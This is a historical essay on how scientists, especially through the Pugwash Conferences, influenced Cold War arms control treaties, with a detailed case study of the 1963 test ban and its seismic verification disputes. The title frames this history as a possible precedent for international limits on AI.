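# Scientists and arms control treaties: epistemic communities, Pugwash and how far they are a precedent for AI

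## What an epistemic community is, what Pugwash was, and how influence on a treaty is traced

Arms control treaties are agreements by which states limit the weapons they test, build or hold. Scientists have tried to shape them since the first years after Hiroshima, when associations of physicists in the United States and Britain called for international control of the atomic bomb. Scientists have also claimed credit for several of the treaties that followed. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite those treaties as precedents. Some have drafted "red lines", which are behaviours or uses of AI that they want governments to ban regardless of the benefits.

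Five agreements make good tests of the scientists' claim. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1996 treaty extended the ban to underground tests. In 1972 the two superpowers limited their defences against each other's missiles in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from the same year. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an environmental agreement, but there too a network of experts pressed governments to act together. Scientists had a part in all five agreements. It is much harder to establish whether the treaties would have been different without them, and doing so requires some theory of how expert opinion becomes government policy.

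### Haas's definition

The political scientist Peter Haas supplied the theory that most scholars start from. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy there requires. The members may come from different disciplines. What makes them a community is that they share four things, which the scientists who campaigned against hydrogen bomb tests in the mid-1950s can illustrate:

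- Values that give them a reason to act together. The campaigners held that a weapon able to end the human race concerned everyone, whichever bloc they lived in.
- Beliefs about cause and effect in their field. They believed that tests scatter radioactive fallout, and that fallout harms people far from the test site.
- Standards for weighing evidence. Measurements of radiation counted with them; a ministry's assurance that the dose was harmless did not.
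- A policy aim that draws on their professional competence. They wanted the tests to stop.

An epistemic community is narrower than "the scientists". Many competent people in the 1950s disputed how dangerous fallout was, and by Haas's definition they were outside the community even if they worked alongside its members. He also rejects the looser usage in which a shared faith in the scientific method is enough, since people with that faith can interpret the same ambiguous data in opposite ways. Members do not have to be natural scientists. In the same issue, Haas studied experts on ozone, and other contributors studied experts on trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling and food aid. The issue also covers bank regulators and the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, but Haas counts these two groups as only "epistemic-like".

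### From uncertainty to lasting policy

Haas's causal argument starts with officials who do not know what their own country's interest is. They may have to decide how to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer, or how to avoid nuclear destruction. The result depends heavily on what other states choose, and nobody can fully estimate the consequences. Political rules of thumb and guesses about a rival's intentions do not help much, so officials seek advice on how the physical or social processes involved work and what will follow if they act.

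Experts then give officials an interpretation of the problem, rather than raw data or a guess, and that interpretation carries a view of the national interest. Sometimes they tell officials outright what the interest is, and at other times they only point out which features of the problem matter and leave officials to draw the conclusion. Either way, the advice reflects the community's wider outlook, including its values.

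In the last, institutional step, officials delegate responsibility to the people whose advice they have come to rely on, and members of the community take posts in ministries and in the secretariats of international bodies. There they can turn an interpretation into routine practice. Haas argues that cooperation built this way may persist after the distribution of power that made it possible has shifted.

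Adler and Haas (2009), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, a Spanish translation of the conclusion they wrote for the same 1992 issue, divide the process into four stages: innovation, diffusion, selection and persistence. Experts help to produce an idea, which then spreads into organisations at home and abroad. Political processes select it or pass it over, and if they select it, the resulting practice may last. Adler and Haas compare this to evolution, except that ideas that fail do not die out. Governments keep them on file, and someone may later reinterpret them and take them up again.

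Claims of credit for a treaty tend to leave out the selection stage. A proposal can reach heads of government and still be left out of the treaty, as the 1962 idea of sealed, unmanned seismic stations was. Adler and Haas expect selection to depend on a community's influence within its own state, because the more influence it gains there, the more likely the state is to use its power to promote the community's ideas. On this view, a meeting of experts from rival countries matters mainly if the participants have influence at home.

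Haas concluded that power within and between states limits the influence of expert networks. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the 1992 issue, found that experts' agreement had its effect only in areas away from political conflict. These limits make the theory harder to apply to nuclear weapons, which were always close to such conflict.

### How Pugwash began

The best-known meeting place for scientists from the rival blocs was the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of private meetings that began in 1957 and continues today. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, trace its origins to March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo was far more powerful than its designers had expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout. The crew fell ill and one man died. The move to hydrogen bombs had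 been quick and secret, but now newspapers everywhere covered it, and scientists began to contradict official statements that fallout posed little danger.

On 9 July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that became known as the Russell-Einstein manifesto. Its eleven signatories included nine Nobel laureates, one of whom, Albert Einstein, had died that April. They warned that hydrogen bombs had put the future of the human race in doubt, asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Russell, a staunch anti-communist, had worked on the text with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, an open communist. Only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, lived in the Eastern bloc.

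Arranging the conference took two years. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, paid for the meeting and lent his estate. The participants agreed to try to influence governments, keep scientists in communication with one another and educate the public. They also set up a Continuing Committee of five, which first met that December. Its members included Russell, the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn and the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat. Rotblat had left the American atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience, and he ran Pugwash as secretary general from 1959 to 1973.

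### How the meetings worked

Pugwash had no membership to join, and people attended its conferences by invitation. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe an openly elitist organisation whose Committee drew up the guest list, often on personal recommendation. A "Pugwashite" was anyone who had attended a conference, and one invitation did not guarantee another. Attendance grew from 22 at the first conference to 175 at London in 1962, and by 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one.

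The conferences usually lasted three to five days. Delegates discussed papers they had read in advance, under a rule that nobody would tell outsiders who had said what. The Committee set aside small private rooms for impromptu talks and held banquets, concerts and picnics in the evenings, which gave delegates from opposing blocs more chances to talk off the record. Afterwards Pugwash published a statement of findings and broad recommendations. In the 1960s it added smaller working groups and study groups, including one on biological weapons.

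Between conferences, national groups did the work. Ten existed by 1962 and about thirty by the early 1970s. Each ran itself but had to report to the Committee every year, send a contribution, and follow nuclear developments at home. Their members were also best placed to carry ideas from the conferences to their own governments, a link that Adler and Haas regard as decisive.

Rotblat said in 1962 that Pugwash participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves." Kraft and Sachse call this claim a myth, but an indispensable one, because it gave scientists a reason to come and to keep coming when relations turned bad. Delegates kept their national loyalties, and in moments of crisis they postured along bloc lines.

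The claim was less true of the Soviet side. Moscow picked delegates it considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference, debriefed them afterwards, and saw Pugwash as a way to advance Soviet interests. Chinese and Czechoslovak scientists worked under similar control. Pugwash's Western leaders knew this and accepted it, because delegates the Kremlin trusted could also carry information back to it. Matthew Evangelista, a historian of these networks, calls this pattern the "paradox of state strength". Soviet scientists had less freedom to dissent than Western scientists but could reach the top of their government more easily. Western scientists often found that officials distrusted them.

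When a Soviet delegate came to support a Western idea at a Pugwash conference, he may have been persuaded and gone home to argue for it, or he may have arrived with instructions to show interest in it. The conference record will look much the same in both cases, so only evidence from inside the Soviet government can show which happened.

### Track II and Track 1.5

Scholars of diplomacy call talks of this kind Track II, meaning unofficial policy discussions between people from rival states who do not represent their governments. Official diplomacy through embassies and summits, known as Track I, was not handling disarmament well in the late 1950s, and the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich later recalled thinking of it as an "outdated chariot".

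Pugwash was purely Track II only briefly, if ever. Kraft and Sachse see a change around the 1960 Moscow conference, after which officials in Washington and London began to regard the meetings as useful and to send people to them. Participants came to include Jerome Wiesner, who later became President Kennedy's science adviser; the strategist Henry Kissinger; and the British defence scientists Solly Zuckerman and John Cockcroft. Diplomats call unofficial talks that include serving officials Track 1.5, and a conference with government advisers on one side and state-selected delegates on the other comes close to this. In 1971, the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted that Pugwash consistently qualified as non-governmental.

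In a 1992 article on nuclear arms control, Emanuel Adler called Pugwash a "switchboard", a place where experts made and kept their connections. This is different from an epistemic community. Around 1960, a group of Americans who did resemble an epistemic community met in a seminar on arms control at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) lists Kissinger, Wiesner, the economist Thomas Schelling and the chemist Paul Doty among the participants. Several of them went on to talk to Soviet scientists at Pugwash and in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, a bilateral offshoot. The Soviet delegates did not begin with the same causal beliefs, least of all about missile defence, so the two sides did not start with a common outlook, though the meetings might produce one. Kraft and Sachse conclude that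 Pugwash resembles Haas's concept of an epistemic community but does not quite fit it.

### Money

Pugwash ran on very little money. Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences, an Austrian foundation covered most of the cost of the third and fourth, and during the 1960s the national academy of sciences in each host country took over the funding. To save on travel, the organisers held conferences alongside large scientific congresses that delegates were already attending.

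Eaton was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and said in public that America should cooperate with the Soviet Union, so the American Pugwash group eventually refused his money to protect its reputation. Other donors were then hard to find. Kraft and Sachse, citing the historian Paul Rubinson's research, report that American funders were wary of anything that seemed leftist and preferred to give to less contentious causes. In 1963 the leaders of the American group estimated that they needed a budget of $50,000, but in most years they made do with about half of that. In 1964 the group took in $21,000 and spent all but $500 of it. By October 1965 it faced a shortfall of about $9,000. The Ford Foundation then supported it with grants that at one point reached about $20,000 a year.

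If Pugwash did shape even one treaty, it did so with very little money. Its small budgets also bear on how plausible the larger claims about its influence are. The group could not run a laboratory or a lobbying operation on $21,000, but it could offer negotiators arguments and introductions.

### What historians can and cannot know

Historians of Pugwash work with thin records. The Committee's minutes typically list agenda points, with perhaps a line on what to do about each. Its members knew that intelligence services were interested in them, so they handled delicate business in person or by telephone. Governments still keep many of the nuclear documents that might show what officials thought of Pugwash's advice classified. The remaining records are scattered among national archives in several languages, which is one reason Kraft, Sachse and their colleagues have studied the movement country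 by country.

A historian can use such material to establish who attended, who paid, what the conference published, and, as Rubinson does for the United States, how far the government distrusted the participants. Usually nobody recorded what one delegate told another on a walk, or whether the second man repeated it to a minister. The early literature adds to the difficulty because participants or people close to them wrote much of it, including two of the standard histories, which Rotblat himself wrote.

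Kraft and colleagues borrow a distinction between direct influence, on a policy, and indirect influence, on the climate of opinion in which officials make policy. They judge that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence, and the sources don't support a much stronger claim. In their later volume, Kraft and Sachse prefer not to make influence, narrowly defined, the main question, and suggest that Pugwash's longevity is a sign of its usefulness. That may be right, but governments had reasons to keep such a forum alive that had nothing to do with taking its advice. Western officials valued it as a way to learn about Kremlin thinking, and Moscow valued it as a platform. Pugwash could have been useful in both ways for decades without affecting any treaty.

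### The credit claimed

Participants have been less cautious. One was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits him and Artsimovich with helping to persuade the Soviet government to accept limits on missile defence. Among Millionshchikov's papers in Moscow, Evangelista found a draft report to the Academy's governing body, dated 24 September 1972, on the results of fifteen years of Pugwash. Millionshchikov wrote that several Pugwash proposals "later became subjects of examination at the government level" and that negotiators used them in working out agreements. He named six agreements: the 1963 test ban, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty, and SALT I, the 1972 agreement that capped both superpowers'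 missile launchers.

This is better evidence than a memoir because Millionshchikov wrote it at the time, for insiders, and knew the Soviet side at first hand. But he was a leading participant reporting on his own movement to his own academy, so he had every reason to present it as worth supporting, and three of the six agreements were only a few months old. He says that governments examined and used the proposals, but does not say that there would have been no treaty without them.

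Others have drawn up their own lists of Pugwash's contributions. Pugwash (1976) said in its newsletter that it could "chalk up certain positive contributions" to four agreements, but admitted in the same passage that it had made little progress against the danger of nuclear war. British Pugwash claims a part in three agreements in *What is Pugwash?*, its account of itself. *Dialogue Across Divides*, a sympathetic history by Christiansen and Simonen (2025), has the longest list, with seven entries for which the meetings "helped lay the groundwork". Christiansen and Simonen also describe the movement's effect on world politics as modest.

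| Agreement | Millionshchikov, 1972 | Pugwash, 1976 | British Pugwash | Christiansen and Simonen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | yes | no | no | no |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| SALT I, 1972 | yes | yes | no | yes |
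| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | later treaty | later treaty | no | yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | later treaty | later treaty | yes | yes |

Only the 1963 test ban appears on every list. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, Underwood (2009) calls Pugwash "instrumental" in that treaty and also credits it with a part in the biological and ABM agreements, then assigns the credit for all three to Rotblat personally. People who agree that Pugwash mattered evidently disagree about which treaties it influenced, and lists that vary this much are unlikely to rest on the same evidence. The 1996 test ban and the Montreal Protocol appear on none of them, so if scientists shaped those two agreements, they did so by other means.

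Outside praise is also weak evidence that Pugwash influenced a treaty. The Nobel committee gave Rotblat and Pugwash the 1995 Peace Prize for their "efforts" to reduce the role of nuclear arms. Kissinger and the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, both acknowledged the value of the movement's work, but neither linked a treaty provision to a Pugwash proposal. Some of the movement's own supporters had doubts, and Pugwash (1979) reported in its newsletter that correspondents thought its formal statements to United Nations conferences had the effect of "an eye-dropper of words in the flood of paper".

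### Four questions for each treaty

To get from claims like these to a judgement, it helps to ask the same things of every case.

Tracing scientists' influence on a treaty requires identifying what they proposed and when. The proposal has to be specific enough to recognise later, and scientists have to have made it before officials took it up. A general wish for fewer weapons is not enough, because governments, churches and protest movements shared it. The contributors to Haas's volume followed a similar rule. They identified what a community believed before it became involved in the policy, without relying on what it did, so that they could not infer its beliefs from the result.

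The strongest evidence that a proposal reached negotiators is a chain of named people and dates, as in one episode outside arms control. In June 1967 a few French, American and Soviet scientists met Rotblat in Paris and worked out a formula for halting the escalation of the Vietnam War. Two Frenchmen at the meeting had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and Kissinger passed their messages between Hanoi and Washington. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, later said that these contacts had prepared the ground for negotiations. The intermediaries are known, and the testimony about their effect comes from an official on the receiving end. The war nevertheless went on for years, so a well-documented route does not prove a large effect.

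Tracing a proposal's influence on a treaty involves identifying which provision contains it. Only the binding text counts, including protocols and annexes, because preambles and signing speeches don't oblige the parties to do anything. There are often two parts to look for, since scientists tended to ask for both a ban and a way to verify compliance, and a treaty may contain one without the other.

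The scientists' counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would probably have happened without them. The way to estimate it is to see what rival explanations predict. Evangelista lists several for Soviet-American cooperation. If rough parity between the two arsenals explains a treaty, the two sides should agree to it when neither would lose by stopping, and they should drop the parts of the scientists' plan that require the military to give something up. If the expense of the arms race explains it, governments should give up the most expensive systems first, and the pressure should be most visible in the poorer Soviet economy. If public protest explains it, governments should concede whatever the public can see and fears, after the protest has grown and mainly where voters matter. Quarrels over other things, such as Vietnam or the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia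 in 1968, should delay agreement.

If experts influenced a treaty, officials should have changed their minds about how the weapon or the hazard works soon after contact with people who held the new view, and the text should have technical features that none of the other pressures would have produced. There should also be differences between governments. Haas's contributors compared policymakers in one country over time, and countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not.

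Several of these explanations can hold at once, and the cases are too few for statistics. A reader of *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested either comparing the talks with a similar conference or listing every major Track II dialogue and its outcome. The second suggestion is right in principle, since successes alone can't show that a movement is effective. But the archives are again a problem, because dialogues that led nowhere leave even fewer records. The study argues more modestly that the discussions may have been unnecessary for the treaty itself, yet necessary for the Soviet side to propose limits as extensive as it did. This kind of influence on the depth of an agreement is easy to miss if the only question is whether scientists secured a treaty.

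## The 1963 test ban: the black box proposal reached Kennedy and Khrushchev but not the treaty

The 1963 test ban ought to be the easiest of the five cases to check. Every list of Pugwash's achievements includes it, and a proposal for sealed, unstaffed seismic stations, which came to be called "black boxes", reached both Kennedy and Khrushchev within weeks of a Pugwash conference in London. The stations were meant to end an argument that government scientists from the two blocs had been having since 1958 about how to police a ban.

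### The experts' system of 1958

In 1957 Soviet and American diplomats both suggested a test ban as a manageable first step towards disarmament. President Eisenhower would not open political talks until scientists had agreed on a way to monitor a ban. Khrushchev called this a delaying tactic but gave way in May 1958 (Barth, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*). Eisenhower's own scientists had already told him that a ban was feasible. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a March 1958 report by a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe. The panel expected a ban to leave the United States ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon. It thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could police a ban, but conceded that underground tests would be hard to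 detect.

At the Geneva Conference of Experts in July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries held thirty sessions on the traces a nuclear explosion leaves, including sound waves, radio signals, radioactive debris and ground tremors. They proposed a network of 170 control posts, which they expected to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Inspectors would visit the site of a suspicious event. The experts left open who would staff the posts and how the controlling body would decide that a visit was necessary.

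The experts finished their report on 21 August, and the next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Negotiations on a treaty opened in Geneva on 31 October. All three powers soon stopped testing, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did on 1 September 1961. Eisenhower had other reasons to act. The Soviet Union had halted its own tests that March, which put Washington under great political pressure. He had also wanted a moratorium for years, against the advice of the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built American bombs. The experts' report gave him an answer to the objection that nobody could check whether a ban was being kept.

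They based their answer on seismic measurements from a single underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons called Rainier, and had to extrapolate everything else from it.

### Why a small explosion looks like an earthquake

A distant seismometer records underground explosions and earthquakes in much the same way, but the first movement of the ground differs. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first movement should be a push at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. An analyst can see that difference in the record of a large event, but in the record of a small one the constant trembling of the ground hides the first movement. On the Alaskan record of the Rainier test, the signal is barely distinguishable from the noise.

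Earthquakes also become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so anyone looking for small tests has to sort through thousands of natural tremors. Identifying the cause of a tremor is harder than detecting it, and may require instruments near the source or a visit to the site.

In October 1958 the United States completed a test series that included seven underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic signals. American seismologists concluded that small explosions made weaker tremors than the Geneva experts had assumed. Soviet diplomats refused for months to discuss the new data, and scientists from the two sides did not meet over it until November 1959. Each delegation fitted a line to the five explosions, relating the magnitude M of the tremor to the yield Y in kilotons (the logarithm is to base ten):

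- American fit: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet fit: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet lines relating magnitude to yield cross at about 45 kilotons and diverge below that. At one kiloton, the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The difference matters because a test's magnitude determines how many earthquakes it can hide among. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The American delegation raised the number to 25,000, and the Soviet delegation lowered it to 7,400 and then to 3,000.

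Much of the dispute concerned which readings to trust. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko excluded low readings from two Californian stations and all readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he considered magnitudes unreliable. The Americans kept every reading. The delegations also disagreed about the American seismograph, which no Soviet scientist defended and no American criticised. Barth found that the scientists divided by nationality on every point. He found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to stress disagreement. The data were limited enough that honest scientists could interpret them as their governments preferred.

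### Hidden explosions

A second American argument did more damage because better seismometers could not easily solve the problem it raised. At the suggestion of the physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, scientists at the RAND Corporation had calculated that setting off a bomb in a very large underground cavity, a method called decoupling, could reduce the shaking of the ground by up to a factor of 300, because the blast has room to spread before it meets rock. On that basis, an explosion of 300 kilotons, twenty times the Hiroshima bomb, could pass for one of a single kiloton.

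The physicist Robert Bacher told American officials in July 1959 that hiding even a ten-kiloton explosion in a cavity would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. He nevertheless reported that the decoupling theory had survived severe scrutiny. Bethe, who wanted a ban, defended it at Geneva alongside its main author, Albert Latter, who opposed one. The Soviet delegation answered that a cavity would make no difference to the signal, or might even strengthen it. Harold Brown, an adviser to the American delegation, wrote home that December that the Soviet scientists accepted decoupling in private and denied it in the public sessions.

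The American scientists had the stronger argument about cavities, but they were wrong about earthquakes. The United States Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor", according to Burr and Montford, and the Soviets had rightly challenged the figure. The Air Force kept the work so secret that a review found the mistake only several years later, after it had affected policy. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, used the faulty count to brief the president, who concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

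The scientists at Geneva shared neither a standard for weighing evidence nor a policy aim, both of which Haas requires of an epistemic community. The United States and Britain responded to this disagreement in February 1960 by proposing to ban all tests except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that the smaller tests also stop while the three countries studied detection together. A summit in Paris was to settle the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections, but it collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. In July the Soviet negotiators offered three inspections a year, while the Western powers wanted twenty.

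### London, September 1962

Staffed control posts on Soviet soil were expensive, and Moscow assumed that foreign staff would spy. At a meeting in May 1960, Doyle Northrup, technical director of the American service that detected foreign tests, startled officials by estimating that 22 posts in the Soviet Union would cost one to five billion dollars. He added that nobody had worked out the cost of "unmanned stations". Officials in Washington were therefore discussing stations without staff more than two years before the London conference. Burr and Montford also quote Secretary of State Christian Herter using the phrase "black box" at that meeting, which they take to mean a seismic station. But Herter said the boxes would spare the United States from declassifying nuclear devices, which makes more sense if he meant sealed explosives for research.

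Individual scientists had also been looking for ways around the deadlock. The American chemist Linus Pauling, a leading campaigner against testing, was in Moscow in December 1961 and wrote to Khrushchev. In the letter, now at Oregon State University, he suggested that the Soviet government invite American and British seismologists to work with their Soviet colleagues.

The tenth Pugwash Conference met in London from 3 to 7 September 1962. Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*, described it as large, formal and scattered over many topics, and reported that everyone who had also attended a small meeting in Cambridge that August found the small one more useful. But the London conference produced the proposal that heads of government took up, which was to place sealed, unstaffed instruments in earthquake-prone areas to record tremors. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explained in its March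 1963 newsletter that an international body or the other side would control the equipment and data collection. A host country would have no foreign technicians living on its territory, and its rival would get records from close to the source.

Accounts differ on who thought of the black box proposal. In his letter of 28 September, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev credited the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney, and said that the American and Soviet participants had approved. Kennedy also named them in October, but in December he told Khrushchev that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal which some American scientists had discussed. British Pugwash (2025) credits American and Russian scientists. Before the end of 1962, Russell and Kissinger disagreed publicly about the scheme in the *New York Times*. Rotblat wrote to the newspaper to say that Russell was correct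 and that it was only a matter of checking records, according to the Russell Archives' catalogue entry, *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635* (2014).

The British claim has the best support. Khrushchev had a reason to present the idea as Western, since that would make it harder for Kennedy to refuse, but Kennedy had no such motive when he repeated the attribution in October. He gave his later version when he was turning the offer down. Penney's part also makes the proposal less unofficial than it sounds, because he had headed the British government's delegation at the 1959 technical talks. A few scientists at the London meeting may have taken an idea already current among officials and presented it where Soviet delegates could endorse it.

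### The letters

Khrushchev's September letter is the best evidence of Pugwash's influence on any treaty. He told Kennedy that states' existing means of detection were quite adequate to police a ban, including on underground tests. To remove American doubts, however, he would accept automatic stations near the borders of the nuclear states, plus two or three on the territory of each, in the areas with the most earthquakes. In return he wanted a treaty banning all tests. As a fallback he offered a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with a five-year moratorium underground. If the Americans resumed underground tests after that, he would consider himself free to test in the atmosphere. He also argued that the governments could move quickly because the scientists in London already seemed to agree.

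Kennedy discussed Khrushchev's letter the next day with Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, both former ambassadors to Moscow, while his secret tape recorder ran. In Naftali and Zelikow's transcript, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, the president objected that he would be accepting an unpoliced moratorium. Thompson asked whether the automatic stations changed that, because if they sent their readings out by radio, the other side would know at once when one stopped working. Bohlen answered that instrument readings could not distinguish some natural shocks from nuclear ones, which was why the Americans wanted to visit the site. Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser, who had attended Pugwash conferences, joined them later, but Kennedy did not tell him about the letter.

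On 8 October Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, called the London suggestions interesting and "worthy of intensive development". His scientists thought two or three stations were far too few, and he also wanted a modest number of inspections. He urged Khrushchev to conclude a ban in the other three environments by 1 January, without a moratorium on underground tests.

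The Cuban missile crisis then interrupted the exchange for two weeks. When it resumed, Soviet officials pressed harder for the black boxes. At the end of November Deputy Premier Anastas Mikoyan proposed to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that they replace staffed stations, but Rusk declined to rely on them. On 19 December Khrushchev named three sites and accepted two or three inspections a year. The same day, a British minister, Joseph Godber, told Parliament that unmanned stations could help if the Soviets put them in the right places, but that they could not identify every event (Hansard 1962).

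Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December, objected that all three sites lay outside the regions of highest seismic activity. Stations there would help to detect tremors but would do little to show which ones were earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, though some could go in neighbouring Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan. American or international observers would have to visit the stations from time to time and set portable seismometers beside the sealed ones. He also denied that the London conference had committed his government to anything. The American signatories, he wrote, did not represent the government, had not discussed the matter with responsible officials and were not seismologists. He took their agreement to mean only that the idea deserved further study.

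That last objection exposed a weakness of unofficial talks. Khrushchev had taken the agreement of prominent American scientists as a signal from Washington, perhaps because his own delegates did not sign such proposals without permission. Kennedy had to explain that the American scientists were not speaking for the government.

Khrushchev agreed on 7 January 1963 to move two of the stations, but the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat the previous October that Washington would accept two to four a year. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, down from twelve to twenty, and his interpreter supported his account. American, British and Soviet diplomats met in New York in January without reaching agreement. Kennedy had privately authorised his representative to settle for five, and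 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the public American figure had dropped to seven by March. Soviet negotiators would not go above three.

### What the difference between three and eight was worth

A little probability shows what the two sides were arguing about. Suppose that in a given year instruments record N events in the Soviet Union which nobody can identify, that k of them are secret tests, and that inspectors visit q of the N, chosen at random. The chance that they visit at least one test is

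P = 1 − C(N−k, q) / C(N, q)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every visit goes to an earthquake.

According to the documents, American officials settled in 1960 on inspecting 20 per cent of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, which they estimated would mean about 20 inspections a year, so N was about 100. With five secret tests and three inspections, the first inspection has a 95/100 chance of missing the tests. If it misses, the second has a 94/99 chance of missing too, and if both miss, the third has a 93/98 chance. The probability that all three miss is the product, 0.856, so the inspectors have about a 14 per cent chance of finding a test. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

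| Inspections a year | One secret test | Five secret tests | Ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 42% |
| 8 | 8% | 35% | 58% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 90% |

Neither side's quota was likely to catch a state that carried out a single secret test. The quotas mattered for a series of tests, which a weapons programme usually needs. Against ten tests, eight inspections are about twice as likely as three to catch at least one. By early 1963 the choice was between three inspections and the five that Kennedy would have accepted. For a series of five tests, the two extra inspections would have raised the chance of detection by nine percentage points.

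The black boxes would have affected the formula by reducing N. If nearby stations had shown that 60 of the hundred events were earthquakes, three inspections among the remaining 40 would have had a 34 per cent chance of reaching one of five tests, almost the same as eight inspections among a hundred. So good stations in the right places could have closed the gap without either side giving up its number. Kennedy's complaint about siting mattered because boxes outside the earthquake zones would have left N almost unchanged. FAS noted reports in March 1963 that Washington might lower its quota if other parts of the verification system were "foolproof".

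The result depends heavily on N, the number of unidentified tremors a year, which nobody knew well. Kistiakowsky had told Eisenhower that about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year were as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. If nobody could identify any of them, ten inspections would have only a 3 per cent chance of reaching at least one of five tests. But that count was too high. By July 1962 an American research programme called Vela had found that fewer tremors could be mistaken for tests than earlier estimates suggested, so each inspection was more likely to find a test than the negotiators had thought when they asked for twenty.

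Random choice is also a simplification, because inspectors would have gone first to places where intelligence showed digging, which would have raised the odds of finding a test. But even a visit to the right place might have found nothing, and Brown had called an inspection's chance of success "very small". Khrushchev had argued in 1959 that the mere possibility of a visit would discourage a potential cheat.

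Khrushchev had stopped thinking of it in those terms by March 1963, when he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection and that Western scientists who wanted inspections were part of a plan to bring spies into the Soviet Union. The suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had spoken privately of the value of getting qualified observers into the country. Khrushchev added in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, an objection that more seismic data could not have answered.

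### What the treaty contains

Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham arrived in Moscow on 15 July 1963 to negotiate for the United States and Britain. They raised a comprehensive ban first, and Khrushchev withdrew every concession he had made on inspection. He would accept only a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which he had proposed in a speech in East Berlin two weeks earlier. The negotiators agreed a text by 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call the treaty the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War.

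The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. The treaty provided for no inspectors, control posts or seismic stations, and each party was to monitor the others by its own means. Inspection was no longer in dispute for the first three environments by September 1961, when Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban with national monitoring alone.

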